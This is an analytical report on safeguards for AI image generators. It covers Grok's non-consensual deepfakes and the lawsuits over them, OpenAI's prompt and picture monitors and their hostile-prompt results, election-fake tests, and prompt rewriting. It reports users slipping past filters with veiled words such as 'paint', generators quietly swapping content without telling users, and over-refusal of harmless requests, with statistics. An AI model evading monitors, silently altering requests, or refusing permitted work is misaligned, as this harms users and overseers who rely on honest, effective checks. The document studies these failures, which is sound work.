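On 8 January, X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying users. On 14 January it announced that the account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes, and DW reported that this applied to paying subscribers too. xAI told the Canadian commissioner that it had extended its protections to the separate Grok app and website that day. But Conger and colleagues reported on 22 January that people could still make sexual content there in private, and Engadget reported that the app was still undressing real people.

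In March, X said that its measures had cut Grok's "unwanted sexual content violations" by about half. The commissioner replied that nobody outside the company knew what number had been halved. In June, the commissioner found that the companies had broken the law and had not shown that their newer safeguards were effective, and that the matter remained unresolved. The companies disagreed and declined a recommendation to suspend Grok Imagine until they could show that its safeguards worked.

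The same week, WIRED reported that Grok was still hosting sexualised pictures of prominent women. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) adds that xAI removed the links WIRED had found. According to the Ukrainian site InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026), WIRED found dozens of images and videos, some stylised and some photorealistic, and users had replaced direct requests with veiled descriptions. These examples show that the safeguards could still fail, but not how often.

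#### The lawsuits

In July 2026 xAI sued a user whom it accused of making child abuse material and non-consensual sexual images. In the suit, the company described Grok as a "neutral tool, subject to user control" (Novak, 2026, *Elon Musk Trained Grok Users to Expect Sexual Deepfakes*). This is the comparison with a pen again, and the Canadian commissioner had already rejected a version of it when X and xAI argued that users bear primary responsibility for what they generate. The commissioner answered that the companies were accountable for having valid consent because they had built the tool, hosted it and collected the photographs as part of a business.

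Oregon and Virginia filed the first suits by US states over Grok's sexual deepfakes on 23 November (Stanciuc, *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes*, 2026). The defendants include SpaceX, which had taken over xAI's parent company in February. Oregon accuses the companies of promoting X and Grok as safe while failing to prevent sexualised images of people without their consent (Oregon Department of Justice, *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok*, 2026). Both states allege that a "spicy mode" let users turn an existing photo of a person into a sexual or nude image or video. Virginia claims that "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature" (OPB, *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

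*Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026) reports the company's reply. The company called such content abhorrent, blamed users who had deliberately broken its terms and worked around its safeguards, and said it had acted promptly to tighten those safeguards. It also said its classifiers now check every prompt and finished picture. Oregon alleges that Grok lacked adequate filters and testing before release. Both accounts could be true if the company improved its checks after the damage, although xAI told the Canadian commissioner that it had filters from the start.

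Oregon also cites a rise in the companies' own reports of suspected child exploitation, from 116,850 in December to 220,234 in January. The rise may reflect more abuse, but the companies had begun searching for such material on 28 December, so some of the increase may come from the new searches.

Both states sued under consumer protection law, which only loosely fits the harm to the person shown. Someone can digitally undress a woman in a photo even if she has never used X and so could not have relied on its promises about safety.

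### Likeness in video

OpenAI tried asking for consent in advance when it released its video generator Sora 2 with a social app in September 2025. In the app, people could record their face and voice to create a reusable likeness, which OpenAI at first called a "cameo". They could choose who used it, see the videos others made with it, and withdraw permission later. Because the app kept a record of these permissions, the generator did not have to determine from an image whether someone had agreed.

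However, permission to appear does not cover every scene. Someone who lets friends use her likeness for jokes has not agreed to a video that humiliates her. OpenAI soon let people add restrictions on how others could portray them, but this solved only part of the problem because nobody can list every unwelcome scene in advance.

OpenAI blocked videos of living public figures who had not opted in. Dead people cannot opt in, but OpenAI allowed videos of historical figures, and users made some of Martin Luther King Jr. that his estate considered disrespectful. Zelda Williams asked people to stop sending her AI videos of her late father, the actor Robin Williams. In October 2025 OpenAI paused videos of King at his estate's request and let representatives of other public figures who had recently died opt out. It also maintained that there are strong free-speech interests in depicting historical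 figures.

The case for a veto is weaker for the dead than for the undressed colleague, because the dead cannot experience humiliation. The case depends on their reputation and on living relatives, so it weakens with time. A teacher who wants a video of Julius Caesar should not need permission from his heirs. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was closing the Sora app, so the app's consent system was in public use for well under a year.

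### What the law requires

Laws differ on whether it is illegal to make an intimate image of someone without consent, or only to publish it. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic AI-made ones. Since May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. DiResta and Szóka note that the act does not require an AI company to stop users from uploading the same photo again to make new versions. The act covers nudity and sexual acts, so many of the bikini pictures fall outside it. In the United Kingdom, it is an offence to create or request an intimate image of an adult without consent, even if nobody publishes it. European Union negotiators agreed in May 2026 to ban AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without consent. Canada's commissioner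 reached a similar standard through privacy law, treating a fake picture of a recognisable person as that person's own information.

### Why pictures alone can't teach consent

Suppose a developer trains a checking model on pictures that people have marked as made with or without consent. Some pictures with opposite marks will look exactly alike. If p is the share of such lookalikes whose subjects agreed, the checker has to treat them all the same way, and its lowest possible error rate is

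min(p, 1 − p)

If the subjects agreed to 30 of every 100 pictures, the most accurate policy is to block all 100, which wrongly blocks 30. More examples can't reduce that number, because the pictures don't show whether the subject agreed. The same limit applies to a generator that learns only from pictures.

The request often contains better evidence than the output of whether the person shown consented. An uploaded photo of a woman with an instruction to remove her clothes strongly suggests that she has not agreed, and a check of the output alone misses both the photo and the instruction. But users can lie about whose photo it is, and they change their wording. X and xAI told the Canadian commissioner that people had obtained explicit pictures with innocuous words such as "paint" and "floss".

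A company can instead adopt a rule that doesn't depend on consent. The commissioner accepted that checking consent may be impractical on a general-purpose platform, and concluded that X and xAI should therefore have prevented sexualised deepfakes effectively. In its November reply, the company said its protections were designed to refuse any request for explicit images of real people. Such a rule also stops a woman from editing a nude photo of herself. That seems a small loss for explicit pictures, but the loss grows if the rule extends to ordinary swimwear. Wherever the line falls, some users will request images that the rule barely allows. After the January restrictions, Conger and colleagues found that Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits.

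A developer could train a generator to follow a blanket rule, or enforce the rule by checking the request and the finished picture. In *Chatbot-driven sexual abuse?*, Fedorczyk (2026) argues that safeguards must be "built in, not bolted on", and the commissioner likewise faulted the companies for not putting robust safeguards in place before launch. But a company can include separate checks in its product from launch, so neither argument settles whether the safeguards belong in the generator itself.

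### Drawn and invented people

Drawing style affects this harm much less than deception. An explicit, recognisable cartoon of the colleague with her name underneath deceives nobody but still sexualises her. It may be less invasive than a realistic picture because it doesn't seem to reveal her actual body. The US act covers only AI-made images that a reasonable person could not tell from real ones, so it probably would not apply to the cartoon.

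Cartoonists mock politicians without permission, and a rule that required consent for every unflattering picture would end political caricature. A cartoonist who draws a minister as a pig at a trough is criticizing greed in office, whereas a sexual picture of the minister usually has no connection to anything the minister has done. Satire and sexual pictures can overlap, as in a cartoon of a naked ruler whose flatterers praise his clothes, so a rule against sexual pictures will sometimes block real satire.

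A picture of a wholly invented adult shows no real person whose consent is missing. People may still object that the picture degrades women in general, but that is a different complaint. Sexual images of invented children are a harder case. DiResta and Szóka explain that US law protects some of them if no real child was involved and they are not obscene, but that several appeals courts have ruled that altered pictures of real children are not protected. A company has good reasons to refuse both, including that they are hard to tell apart and that the generator may have learned from pictures of real abuse. Harm to the person shown explains only the refusal to alter pictures of real children.

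Telling whether a person is real or invented is difficult. A model may recognise a film star, but a private person's face looks no different from one a generator made up, and an uploaded "photo" may be generated too.

### Sexual and false text about real people

Text can wrong a person in the same way. If the man had a language model write an explicit story about his colleague and sent it round the office marked as fiction, she would have much the same complaint, and nothing in the story would show whether she had agreed to it. A false claim that she stole money is different, because the damage depends on people believing the claim, and a retraction can undo much of it. A realistic picture may well be worse than the story, since people take it in at a glance and it shows her face. But both violate the principle that nobody should make sexual material about a real person without consent, and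 developers could use a record of consent like Sora's for language models too.

To write about a particular woman, a language model generally needs her name or some facts about her, and a filter can look for those. An image editor needs only a photo of her, and the user may not know her name. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh quotes a post that asks readers if they ever wanted to see "your neighbor or a girl you know without clothes". A list of protected names would not protect the neighbour, so an image system needs some other way to recognise that an uploaded photo may show a real person.

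## Refusing, blocking and altering a request

Rules about likeness, hateful symbols and sexual content have little effect unless a system can refuse, block or alter a request. A language model can refuse in text, the medium it already works in. If a user asks for an explicit story about a colleague, the model can decline, explain why, and offer a story about invented people instead. It can also carry out part of a request and identify what it left out.

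A plain image generator can't do any of this, because its decoder turns whatever the network produces into pixels and every request ends in a picture. A developer could train the network to return a grey square for forbidden prompts, but users would not know whether they were looking at a refusal, a fault or an odd interpretation of their prompt. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation*, criticize existing systems that respond to harmful prompts with black images or mosaics. Recent generators can draw legible text, so one could return a sign that reads "I can't make this picture", but the same image would also be the correct response to a request for a picture of that sign.

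An image service can refuse a request even if the generator inside it cannot, because the service can show a written message in place of a picture. The company that runs the service decides whether the refusal is clear.

### Four responses to an unwelcome request

Suppose a user asks for a realistic photo of a man pushing a thick stack of mail ballots into a drop box. The picture could illustrate a thriller or support a false story about election fraud. A company that doesn't want to supply it can respond in several ways.

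In a refusal, the system tells the user that it will not do what they asked. Blocking means an automatic check stops the request or withholds the finished picture. Prompt rewriting, which some systems use to add detail, can also make a request milder, for example by replacing "photo" with "cartoon". Unannounced substitution occurs when the system then delivers the altered picture without telling the user about the change.

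| Response | What the user receives | What the user can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | A statement that the system won't make the picture | That a rule applies, and which one if the statement gives a reason |
| Blocking | No picture, and perhaps only an error message | That something stopped the request, but not always that a rule was the cause |
| Rewriting with a notice | A different picture and a note about the change | What the system changed, so the user can object or look elsewhere |
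| Unannounced substitution | A different picture | Nothing, unless the user spots the difference |

Refusing, blocking and altering a request overlap in practice. A block with a clear explanation works as a refusal. Much prompt rewriting has nothing to do with safety, and users don't need a warning about changes like adding soft lighting to a picture of a cat.

Language models can also quietly substitute something the user didn't ask for, such as vague advice instead of exact instructions. Substitutions are easier to miss in pictures, because every picture contains many details that nobody requested. If the man at the drop box is holding ordinary letters, the user may well assume that the generator misunderstood the prompt.

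### OpenAI's checks, step by step

A safety stack is the set of checks around a generator. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes the stack for two image models, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst and GPT-Image-2.5-Flare.

When a user sends a request, a language model first compares it with the company's policies. If it finds a violation, the system refuses and the request never reaches the image model. OpenAI calls these "upstream refusals".

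A request that passes goes to the image system, where another model acts as a monitor. OpenAI trained it to use both text and pictures to reason about the company's policies and the intent behind a prompt. The monitor checks the words and any uploaded pictures before generation starts. The system also analyses them together, since an ordinary photo and an innocent-looking instruction can combine into a request to undress someone.

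If the request passes again, the generator makes the picture, and the monitor checks it before the user sees it. For biological risks, OpenAI also reviews conversations afterwards with help from human reviewers and suspends some accounts that show a pattern of misuse.

Tests of ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April indicate that checking both the prompt and the picture is useful. OpenAI took 685 forbidden pictures from that version's instant mode and worked out which ones each check would have caught. The prompt check caught 77.2%, the picture check caught 87.3%, and the two together caught 96.1%. A company that checked only prompts would have missed nearly a quarter of the forbidden pictures. The remedy is to add a checker that can interpret pictures, which requires no change to the generator.

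*Introducing Images 2.6* (OpenAI, 4 November 2026) announced a newer version with faster generation and animated GIFs. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a system card for this version that covers safety evaluations and safeguards. The results below are for version 2.5, which predates the animated GIFs, so they don't cover harm that emerges only from a sequence of frames.

### Results on hostile prompts

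OpenAI tested version 2.5 on prompts it had written to produce forbidden pictures. For Sunburst, 77.0% of the prompts led to a safe picture. The checks blocked another 21.9%, and the remaining 1.09% led to an unsafe picture that the user would have seen.

These figures also give the share of unsafe attempts that the checks stopped:

share stopped = blocked ÷ (blocked + unsafe pictures shown)

For all prompts together, this is 21.9 ÷ (21.9 + 1.09), or about 95%. The share varies considerably with the subject:

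| Prompts about | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown | Share of unsafe attempts stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 95% |
| Sexual content | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 99% |
| Politics | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 96% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 78% |

The last column assumes that every blocked request would have produced an unsafe picture. That is probably not quite true, but even if a fifth of the blocked requests would have produced harmless pictures, the share stopped would still be 94%.

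The figure for wrongdoing is the worst in the table and quite uncertain. The published percentages fit a set of about 245 prompts, where the checks blocked 25 and let 7 unsafe pictures through. With so few cases, the true share stopped could easily be between about 60% and 90%. Sunburst showed no unsafe pictures for extremism, but that result seems to rest on only 39 prompts.

Comparisons over time need similar care. The April results imply that Images 2.0 showed an unsafe picture for 0.87% of hostile prompts in instant mode. In September, when OpenAI used Images 2.0 as the baseline for version 2.5, the figure was 1.64%. Presumably the prompts, the grading or the checks had changed. The September test found no statistically significant differences between versions in how often they showed unsafe pictures.

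Ordinary users rarely write prompts like these, so the 1.09% rate doesn't apply to normal use. But people now make 4 billion pictures a week with OpenAI's models. If one request in 10,000 were as hostile as the test prompts, that would be 400,000 requests a week, and about 4,400 unsafe pictures would reach users.

### Where the safe pictures come from

The 77.0% of prompts that led to safe pictures are the hardest part of the results to interpret. OpenAI designed every prompt to produce something forbidden, so most of these users would presumably not have got the picture they wanted. The pictures could have been safe for several reasons. OpenAI filters explicit and other harmful material out of its training data, so the generator may not have learned to draw some subjects well. A language model may have softened the request before it reached the generator. The generator may have misinterpreted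 the prompt, or the prompt may have been milder than OpenAI intended.

The published figures combine all these cases, so they don't show how much of the safety comes from the generator itself or whether the system told users that it had changed their requests. A response would count as safe whether the system offered an alternative picture with a polite explanation or substituted one without saying so.

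The system returned a safe picture for about one in ten sexual prompts and nine in ten political prompts. For sexual prompts, nearly all the protection came from blocking. Political requests may get more safe pictures because they have more acceptable versions, such as a cartoon of the same event, while a request for a sexual picture has few harmless versions that the user would recognise as an answer.

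The April tests give more direct evidence that changing the request matters. Images 2.0 produced forbidden pictures at a lower rate in its reasoning mode, called thinking mode. OpenAI attributes this to having trained the reasoning model to turn harmful requests into safe ones, a method it calls "safe completions". The improvement therefore came at least partly from the reasoning model changing what the generator drew.

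The final benefit was much smaller than the early one. In thinking mode, the checks missed 12.5% of the forbidden pictures, compared with 3.9% in instant mode. If they had missed only 3.9% in thinking mode too, users would have seen an unsafe picture for about 0.26% of prompts:

0.067 × 0.039 ≈ 0.0026

The actual figure was 0.84%, almost the same as the 0.87% for instant mode, probably because the reasoning model had already dealt with the obvious cases, leaving the pictures that were hardest to judge. Developers therefore can't estimate the safety of a stack by multiplying the failure rates of its parts, since the same difficult cases may get past several parts.

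OpenAI could find out what the generator contributes by running the prompts with all rewriting and checking switched off, then adding the parts back one at a time. The April figures provide part of this breakdown, with separate results for the prompt check and the picture check, but the September figures do not.

### Tests with false election pictures

The Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, tested both text and pictures before the US midterm elections of November 2026. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a study that ran from February to August and further tests in October.

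The researchers first gave six chatbots false claims about elections, using the profiles and social media posts of people who deny election results. All six consistently declined to endorse the claims, even when the researchers pressed them. When asked whether someone could rig an election by bribing one election worker, Anthropic's Claude rejected the idea and explained the safeguards that make it implausible. It made a small mistake in saying that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires.

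The results for pictures, video and sound were much worse. Every tool the researchers tested produced convincing false content. The pictures included a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box, an official-looking federal memo about millions of ineligible voters, and a fictitious raid on a voter registration drive. Most chatbots failed to recognise such material as AI-generated, even when they had made it themselves, so companies can't count on later detection to catch false content that their generators fail to block.

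The researchers asked the chatbots whether false claims were true but asked the image tools to fabricate evidence, so the results do not show that developers have aligned text but not pictures. A closer comparison would be to ask a language model for a fake memo or news report, which these models do sometimes write. Ahmed also reports that Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to write copy for almost 100 fabricated news stories before OpenAI stopped them.

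The tests do show that a product can handle election claims well in conversation and still supply false pictures.

#### Ordinary mail and cartoons

Some tools avoided the most incriminating part of a request without refusing. When the researchers asked the video and image service Runway for a picture of someone tampering with mail ballots, it created the scene but replaced the ballots with ordinary mail. Ahmed objects that people can easily reverse such a change and argues that an outright refusal may sometimes be better.

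Another disadvantage of the swap, even if nobody could reverse it, is that users may not recognize it. A teacher preparing a lesson on election fraud might not notice the missing ballots, or might assume the generator made a mistake. The teacher can't tell from the picture whether Runway made the change deliberately or the generator misread the prompt, which is a good reason to include a notice.

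ChatGPT's responses improved during the year. In the first round, it occasionally produced realistic fakes, but by October it consistently answered prompts about election fraud with cartoons. A cartoon keeps the subject but doesn't look like evidence, which deals with the main danger of a false photograph. The change is also more open than Runway's, because anyone who asked for a photo can see that they got a drawing. However, a film-maker who needs a realistic prop still doesn't get one.

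When the researchers asked ChatGPT for a fake memo from the Department of Homeland Security, a slower version declined but offered to make one with a "FICTIONAL/SAMPLE" watermark, which it would not remove. The faster version would remove it. By October, OpenAI had closed that gap. The slower version refused to make the memo, and the faster one drew a cartoon of it. For some users, such as teachers or film-makers, the earlier labelled memo may have been more useful than either response, provided that people couldn't easily remove the label.

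In *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election*, Ahmed and Doyle (2026) repeated the tests on six image generators in October and found real safety improvements at only one company. Google's Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its pictures, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, although it garbled some of the text.

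NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new generator made pictures relaying false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own figure of 0.35% for unsafe political pictures, though the two tests may have used different prompts or counted different things as unsafe. A picture can relay a false claim about a candidate without breaking a company's policy as its grader applies it, so users may get misleading pictures even when the violation rate is low.

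The problem also predates these models. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Image Factories* found in 2024 that leading image tools created election disinformation in 41% of cases. The three groups used different prompts and tools, so their results don't show whether the problem has grown.

### Stopping harmless requests

A system that refused everything would pass any test that checks only whether it refuses harmful requests. Over-refusal means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. A hospital may need a diagram of a breast examination, and a charity may need a poster about domestic violence. Both requests involve words and shapes that a filter is likely to screen for.

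Even an accurate check can stop many more harmless requests than harmful ones, because harmless requests are so much more common. Suppose 1,000 requests in a million are harmful. A check that catches 95% of them, and wrongly stops 1% of the rest, would have these results:

harmful requests stopped: 1,000 × 0.95 = 950

harmless requests stopped: 999,000 × 0.01 = 9,990

About 91% of the people whose requests it stopped would have done nothing wrong. OpenAI reports no rate of wrongly stopped requests for Images 2.5, because every test prompt was hostile. A higher share of unsafe attempts stopped could therefore come from better judgment or stricter checks.

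Ziheng Cheng and colleagues built OVERT in 2025 to test for over-refusal. It contains 4,600 benign prompts that look harmful and 1,785 harmful ones. A developer can use the two sets together to see whether a system distinguishes between them or declines more of both. Cheng and colleagues found that over-refusal was widespread among leading image generators. The models they tested are now old, so their refusal rates are a poor guide to current products, but the method still applies.

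Language models also over-refuse, and the same principle applies to both media, but users may find over-refusal harder to correct with image generators. When a chatbot declines a question, the user can explain its purpose in the next message, while a standalone image service may offer only an error and an empty prompt box. Putting a chat model in front of the generator lets users explain, although false explanations are hard to tell from true ones.

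### Rewriting a prompt to make it safe

Rewriting a request is attractive because it might prevent harm while still giving the user a result. Zhao and colleagues designed a system for this, VALOR, which puts a language model between the user and the generator.

VALOR starts by testing the prompt for blocked words. It also turns the prompt into a vector and compares it with the vectors of known unsafe phrases, so it can catch a harmful request that uses different words. Another test looks for acceptable things that become offensive in combination. Zhao and colleagues give the example of two women pole dancing, which may be fine at a party but not at a funeral or in a session of Congress. VALOR flags a prompt p if

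highest cos(p, sensitive place) > t and highest cos(p, inappropriate act) > t

Here cos measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and t is a threshold. A prompt has to resemble both a listed place and a listed act to be caught, so a prompt that only mentions a funeral passes.

VALOR also analyses the prompt's grammar to find negations, because image generators often handle them badly. A prompt stating that naked running is forbidden may still produce naked runners. A language model interprets the sentence correctly, but the generator may respond mainly to the things in it that can be pictured.

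If VALOR finds a problem, a language model rewrites the prompt, following instructions for that kind of problem. The generator then makes a picture, and a separate checker inspects it. If the picture is unsafe, VALOR adds a phrase such as "in illustration style" and tries again. The effect is similar to ChatGPT's election cartoons, although OpenAI may have produced those in another way.

Zhao and colleagues tested VALOR with four language models and four generators. On prompts that earlier researchers had designed to defeat safeguards, Stable Diffusion 3.5 produced safe pictures 72.2% of the time on its own and 94.7% of the time with VALOR and Llama 3.2, a language model with 3 billion parameters. VALOR did not change the generator's parameters. PixArt-α improved less, from 93.7% to 98.7%.

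The choice of language model made a large difference. On prompts with negations and similar ambiguities, the smallest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, missed about a third of the problem cases. Llama 3.2 classified at least 98.9% of all the prompts correctly. Much stronger language models are now available, so the approach would probably work better.

Deciding what to rewrite is harder. A picture of pole dancing in Congress could be ordinary satire about politicians who perform for donors. VALOR's rule, which uses the developer's lists of places and acts, treats it as a violation of social norms. VALOR's instructions for explicit and violent content also forbid the language model from using words such as "blood", "drug" and "suicide". If VALOR flagged a request for a suicide-prevention poster, the rewritten prompt could omit the poster's subject.

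When Cheng and colleagues rewrote prompts to reduce over-refusal, the new prompts often departed from the meaning of the originals. A rewritten prompt may avoid a refusal and still leave the user no better off, so researchers need to measure whether users got what they asked for as well as whether they got a picture.

### The honesty of quiet changes

Zhao and colleagues borrow their aims from work on language models, where a common standard is that a system should be helpful, harmless and honest. They take honesty in pictures to mean staying faithful to what the user intended. This omits being open about what one has done, which people usually consider part of honesty. VALOR replaces the user's prompt with a rewritten one and has no step that tells the user.

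Companies have some reasons not to tell users about changes to their requests. Explaining in detail what triggered a filter would help people who want to get around it. A warning can also feel like an accusation to someone who made an innocent request, and constant notices about small changes would be tiresome. A user who asked for a picture of friends at a party may be happy with the result and not want to know that the system adjusted the prompt.

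Secretly altering a request causes problems whether or not the user is happy with the image. If a journalist asks for an illustration of ballot tampering and the generator substitutes a picture of someone posting letters, publishing it gives readers the wrong idea of the story. Unaware of the change, the journalist can't correct it or complain that the rule was too strict. Secret changes also make generators harder to audit, as with the suspected hidden diversity prompts in DALL·E 2.

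A reasonable rule would require the system to tell users when it changes a detail they specified, but not when it fills in one they left open. If a user asks for a picture of ballots in a ballot box, the system may choose the lighting without mentioning it, but it should tell the user if it draws letters instead of ballots. The message can be short, such as "We changed part of your request to comply with our rules." Such a message reveals little to someone trying to defeat the filter, who could usually see the change anyway, and it gives an innocent user the chance to rephrase or go elsewhere.

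The rule would work equally well for a language model that leaves out part of an answer. The same principle of honesty seems to suit pictures, but applying it to them takes more care because viewers can easily mistake an altered detail for a default or an error. The notice can come from the product built around the generator. A chat product can put it beside the picture, and a service for automated requests can return it as a separate field that the customer's software reads.

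### When there is nothing to refuse

Requests are refused or rewritten on the assumption that something is wrong with them, but a generator can also produce a harmful image from a harmless request. In *Harm Amplification in Text-to-Image Models* (2024), Susan Hao and colleagues studied cases where a generator adds harm that the prompt did not contain. They argue that this may be a greater risk than hostile prompts, because people see harmful pictures without having looked for them.

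A prompt that is harmless as text can produce an unsafe picture. Unmodified Stable Diffusion responded to "a gorgeous woman" with nudity, and Zhao and colleagues note that the word "zombie", or the name of a performer whom people associate with sexual images, may also lead to unsafe pictures. The model learns these associations in training, and the user may not know about them.

The basic idea of harm amplification is to judge a picture in relation to its prompt. In a simplified form, if h is a harm score from 0 to 1, then

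amplification = h(picture) − h(prompt)

Suppose the prompt "a gorgeous woman" scores 0.1 and the resulting nude scores 0.8, so the amplification is 0.7. If someone explicitly asks for a nude and gets the same picture, the prompt might also score 0.8, which makes the amplification zero. The picture may break a company's rules in both cases, but the generator introduced the problem only in the first. A test that scores only the finished pictures would treat the two cases alike.

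An image generator may produce a nude when the user asked only for a gorgeous woman. A check on the prompt could prevent this only by blocking every such request, including the many that would have led to acceptable pictures. A check on the finished picture would catch the nude, but telling the user that the request broke the rules would be false and somewhat insulting. The system should instead discard the picture and try again with different noise. This isn't dishonest, since the user still gets what they asked for.

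It also costs little if the generator fails only occasionally. If a share q of the pictures from a prompt is unacceptable, and each attempt is independent, the average number of attempts needed is

1 ÷ (1 − q)

At q = 0.3, this takes about 1.4 attempts on average. At q = 0.9, it takes 10, and the company would do better to change the prompt or the generator. Redrawing also works only if the checker recognises the harm. A nudity checker won't flag the images if nearly every "gorgeous woman" is clothed but posed in a sexual way.

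Language models can also amplify an innocent question into a harmful reply, but image generators have more opportunities to add something harmful because they fill in many details the user didn't request. A company that runs its own service can catch many of these additions by checking pictures and redrawing them. Users of open-weight generators may have no such check, in which case any protection must come from the generator itself.

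## Removing content from training data and from trained models

Developers can protect users of open-weight generators by making the generators unable to draw certain things. They can leave pictures of those things out of the training data, or they can use concept erasure, which edits a trained generator so that it no longer produces a given subject or style. Both methods affect the model's parameters, so every downloaded copy includes the protection.

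### Inability and restraint

Alignment by inability means that a system complies with a rule only because it cannot break it. A generator that cannot draw a naked body has not judged that it shouldn't, just as a person isn't honest merely because they can't pick locks. Restraint means that a system could produce a picture but declines some requests for it and accepts others. A chat product exercises restraint if it draws a breast examination for a nursing course but refuses to depict a user's colleague undressed.

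People who see the pictures may not notice any difference between a system that can't make certain content and one that can but doesn't. For material that nobody has a good reason to make, such as sexual pictures of real children, inability may even be safer, because clever wording can sometimes get around restraint but can't supply an ability the system lacks.

The difference between inability and refusal matters more when a subject has both good and bad uses, since inability rules out both. It also matters when a harmful request involves nothing the developer thought to remove. A system that can apply the reason behind a rule might decline such a request, whereas one that only lacks certain subjects will carry it out. And if somebody restores the missing ability, nothing else in the generator prevents its use.

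Current generators have few built-in limits on what they produce. The language models and checks around them usually provide those limits. In practice, developers often have to choose between making a generator unable to produce certain content and having the product block it.

### Filtering the training data

*DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) describes how OpenAI removed sexual and graphically violent pictures from a collection of several hundred million before training DALL·E 2. The team defined each category, collected a few hundred examples of pictures inside and outside it, and trained a classifier on them. People then labelled pictures that were difficult for the classifier, and the team retrained it. OpenAI set the final version to remove anything doubtful, because a developer can always train a model on more data later but can't easily remove what it has learned. The filters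 removed about 5% of the data, and most of those pictures broke none of OpenAI's rules.

To measure the effect of filtering, OpenAI trained two versions of its earlier generator GLIDE with the same settings, one on all the data and one on the filtered data. The filtered version produced less explicit material, as intended, but the people in its images also changed for prompts unrelated to sex or violence. For "a ceo", the unfiltered version generated more men than women, and the filtered version generated men almost exclusively.

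OpenAI suggested two causes. The original data may have shown women in sexual contexts more often than men, and the classifier itself may have been more likely to flag images of women. Caption counts confirmed the imbalance, as filtering cut the frequency of the word "woman" by 14% and of "man" by only 6%.

The team corrected this by giving the remaining pictures different weights in training. Suppose a collection is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Two cats then remain for every dog, and counting each dog twice restores the balance. To do this without choosing the categories by hand, OpenAI trained another classifier to estimate whether a picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered collection:

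weight = P(unfiltered | picture) ÷ P(filtered | picture)

If the classifier gives a picture an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered collection, its weight is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. Kinds of pictures that the filter often removed therefore count for more. The Decoder reports that after this reweighting, "woman" was about 1% less common than before filtering and "man" about 1% more common. Filtering alone had made "woman" about 9% less common relative to "man", and reweighting reduced that to about 2%.

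Reweighting only undoes the bias that the filter added, so a generator that would have shown too many male executives without the filter still does. If a filter removes most photographs of women at the beach, reweighting makes the few that remain count for more but adds no new ones, so the generator learns from a narrower set. OpenAI's filter for sexual content also changed who appeared as a chief executive, which shows that developers can't treat decency and fair portrayal as separate projects.

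OpenAI later made its training data filters less selective, which enlarged the dataset and reduced the bias against generating women, according to the *DALL·E 3 System Card*. The card also lists ChatGPT's refusals among the system's other safeguards. Such safeguards allow a company to release a generator that can draw a wider range of images.

#### Stable Diffusion 2

Stability AI, which develops Stable Diffusion, was less able to make that exchange because it published its models' parameters. It removed adult content from the training data for version 2.0, released in November 2022. According to Fortune (2022), the company's founder, Emad Mostaque, told users that it had to choose between stopping people from generating images of children and stopping them from generating pornographic ones.

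Deleting only abusive pictures would not have been enough, because generators can combine subjects that never appear together in their training data. They learn what individual words depict from many different captions, and much of their usefulness comes from combining these subjects in new ways. In *Erasing Concept Combinations from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, Nie, Yao and colleagues (2025) give the example of "kids drink wine", where each part is harmless. They add that a generator trained without any pictures of Superman might still draw him by combining a man, blue tights and a red cape. Filtering the data doesn't remove the ability to combine what remains, so to prevent a combination reliably, the developer has to remove one of its parts.

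Filtering the training data removed only some of Stable Diffusion's ability to draw nudity. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) ran 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. Version 1.4 returned 796 pictures with exposed body parts, and version 2.0, which was trained on filtered data, returned 417. This 48% reduction required training a model from scratch, which took 150,000 hours of processor time.

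Some users objected to the loss. A moderator of a community for adult images, quoted by The Decoder, argued that nobody stops an artist's brush from drawing anything. Mostaque answered that no critic had explained why anyone should publish a model that could generate both children and pornography. His reply is strong for a model that anyone can run unsupervised, but it would be weaker if a company checked every finished picture.

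Others complained about quality, and Stability AI partly agreed. In *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), the company announced a less aggressive adult-content filter that removed fewer harmless pictures, and reported better anatomy and hands. The original filter probably contributed to the earlier problems, but Gandikota and colleagues caution that retraining is too expensive for anyone to trace particular losses in quality to particular changes in the data.

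### Steering away during generation

A developer can also leave the trained generator alone and change how it removes noise. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, extended the guidance formula that makes a picture follow its prompt. At each step the program makes a third prediction, using a list of unwanted things such as violence, nudity and humiliation, and steers away from it:

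guided prediction = e(x) + w[e(x,c) − e(x) − g]

g = m[e(x,s) − e(x)]

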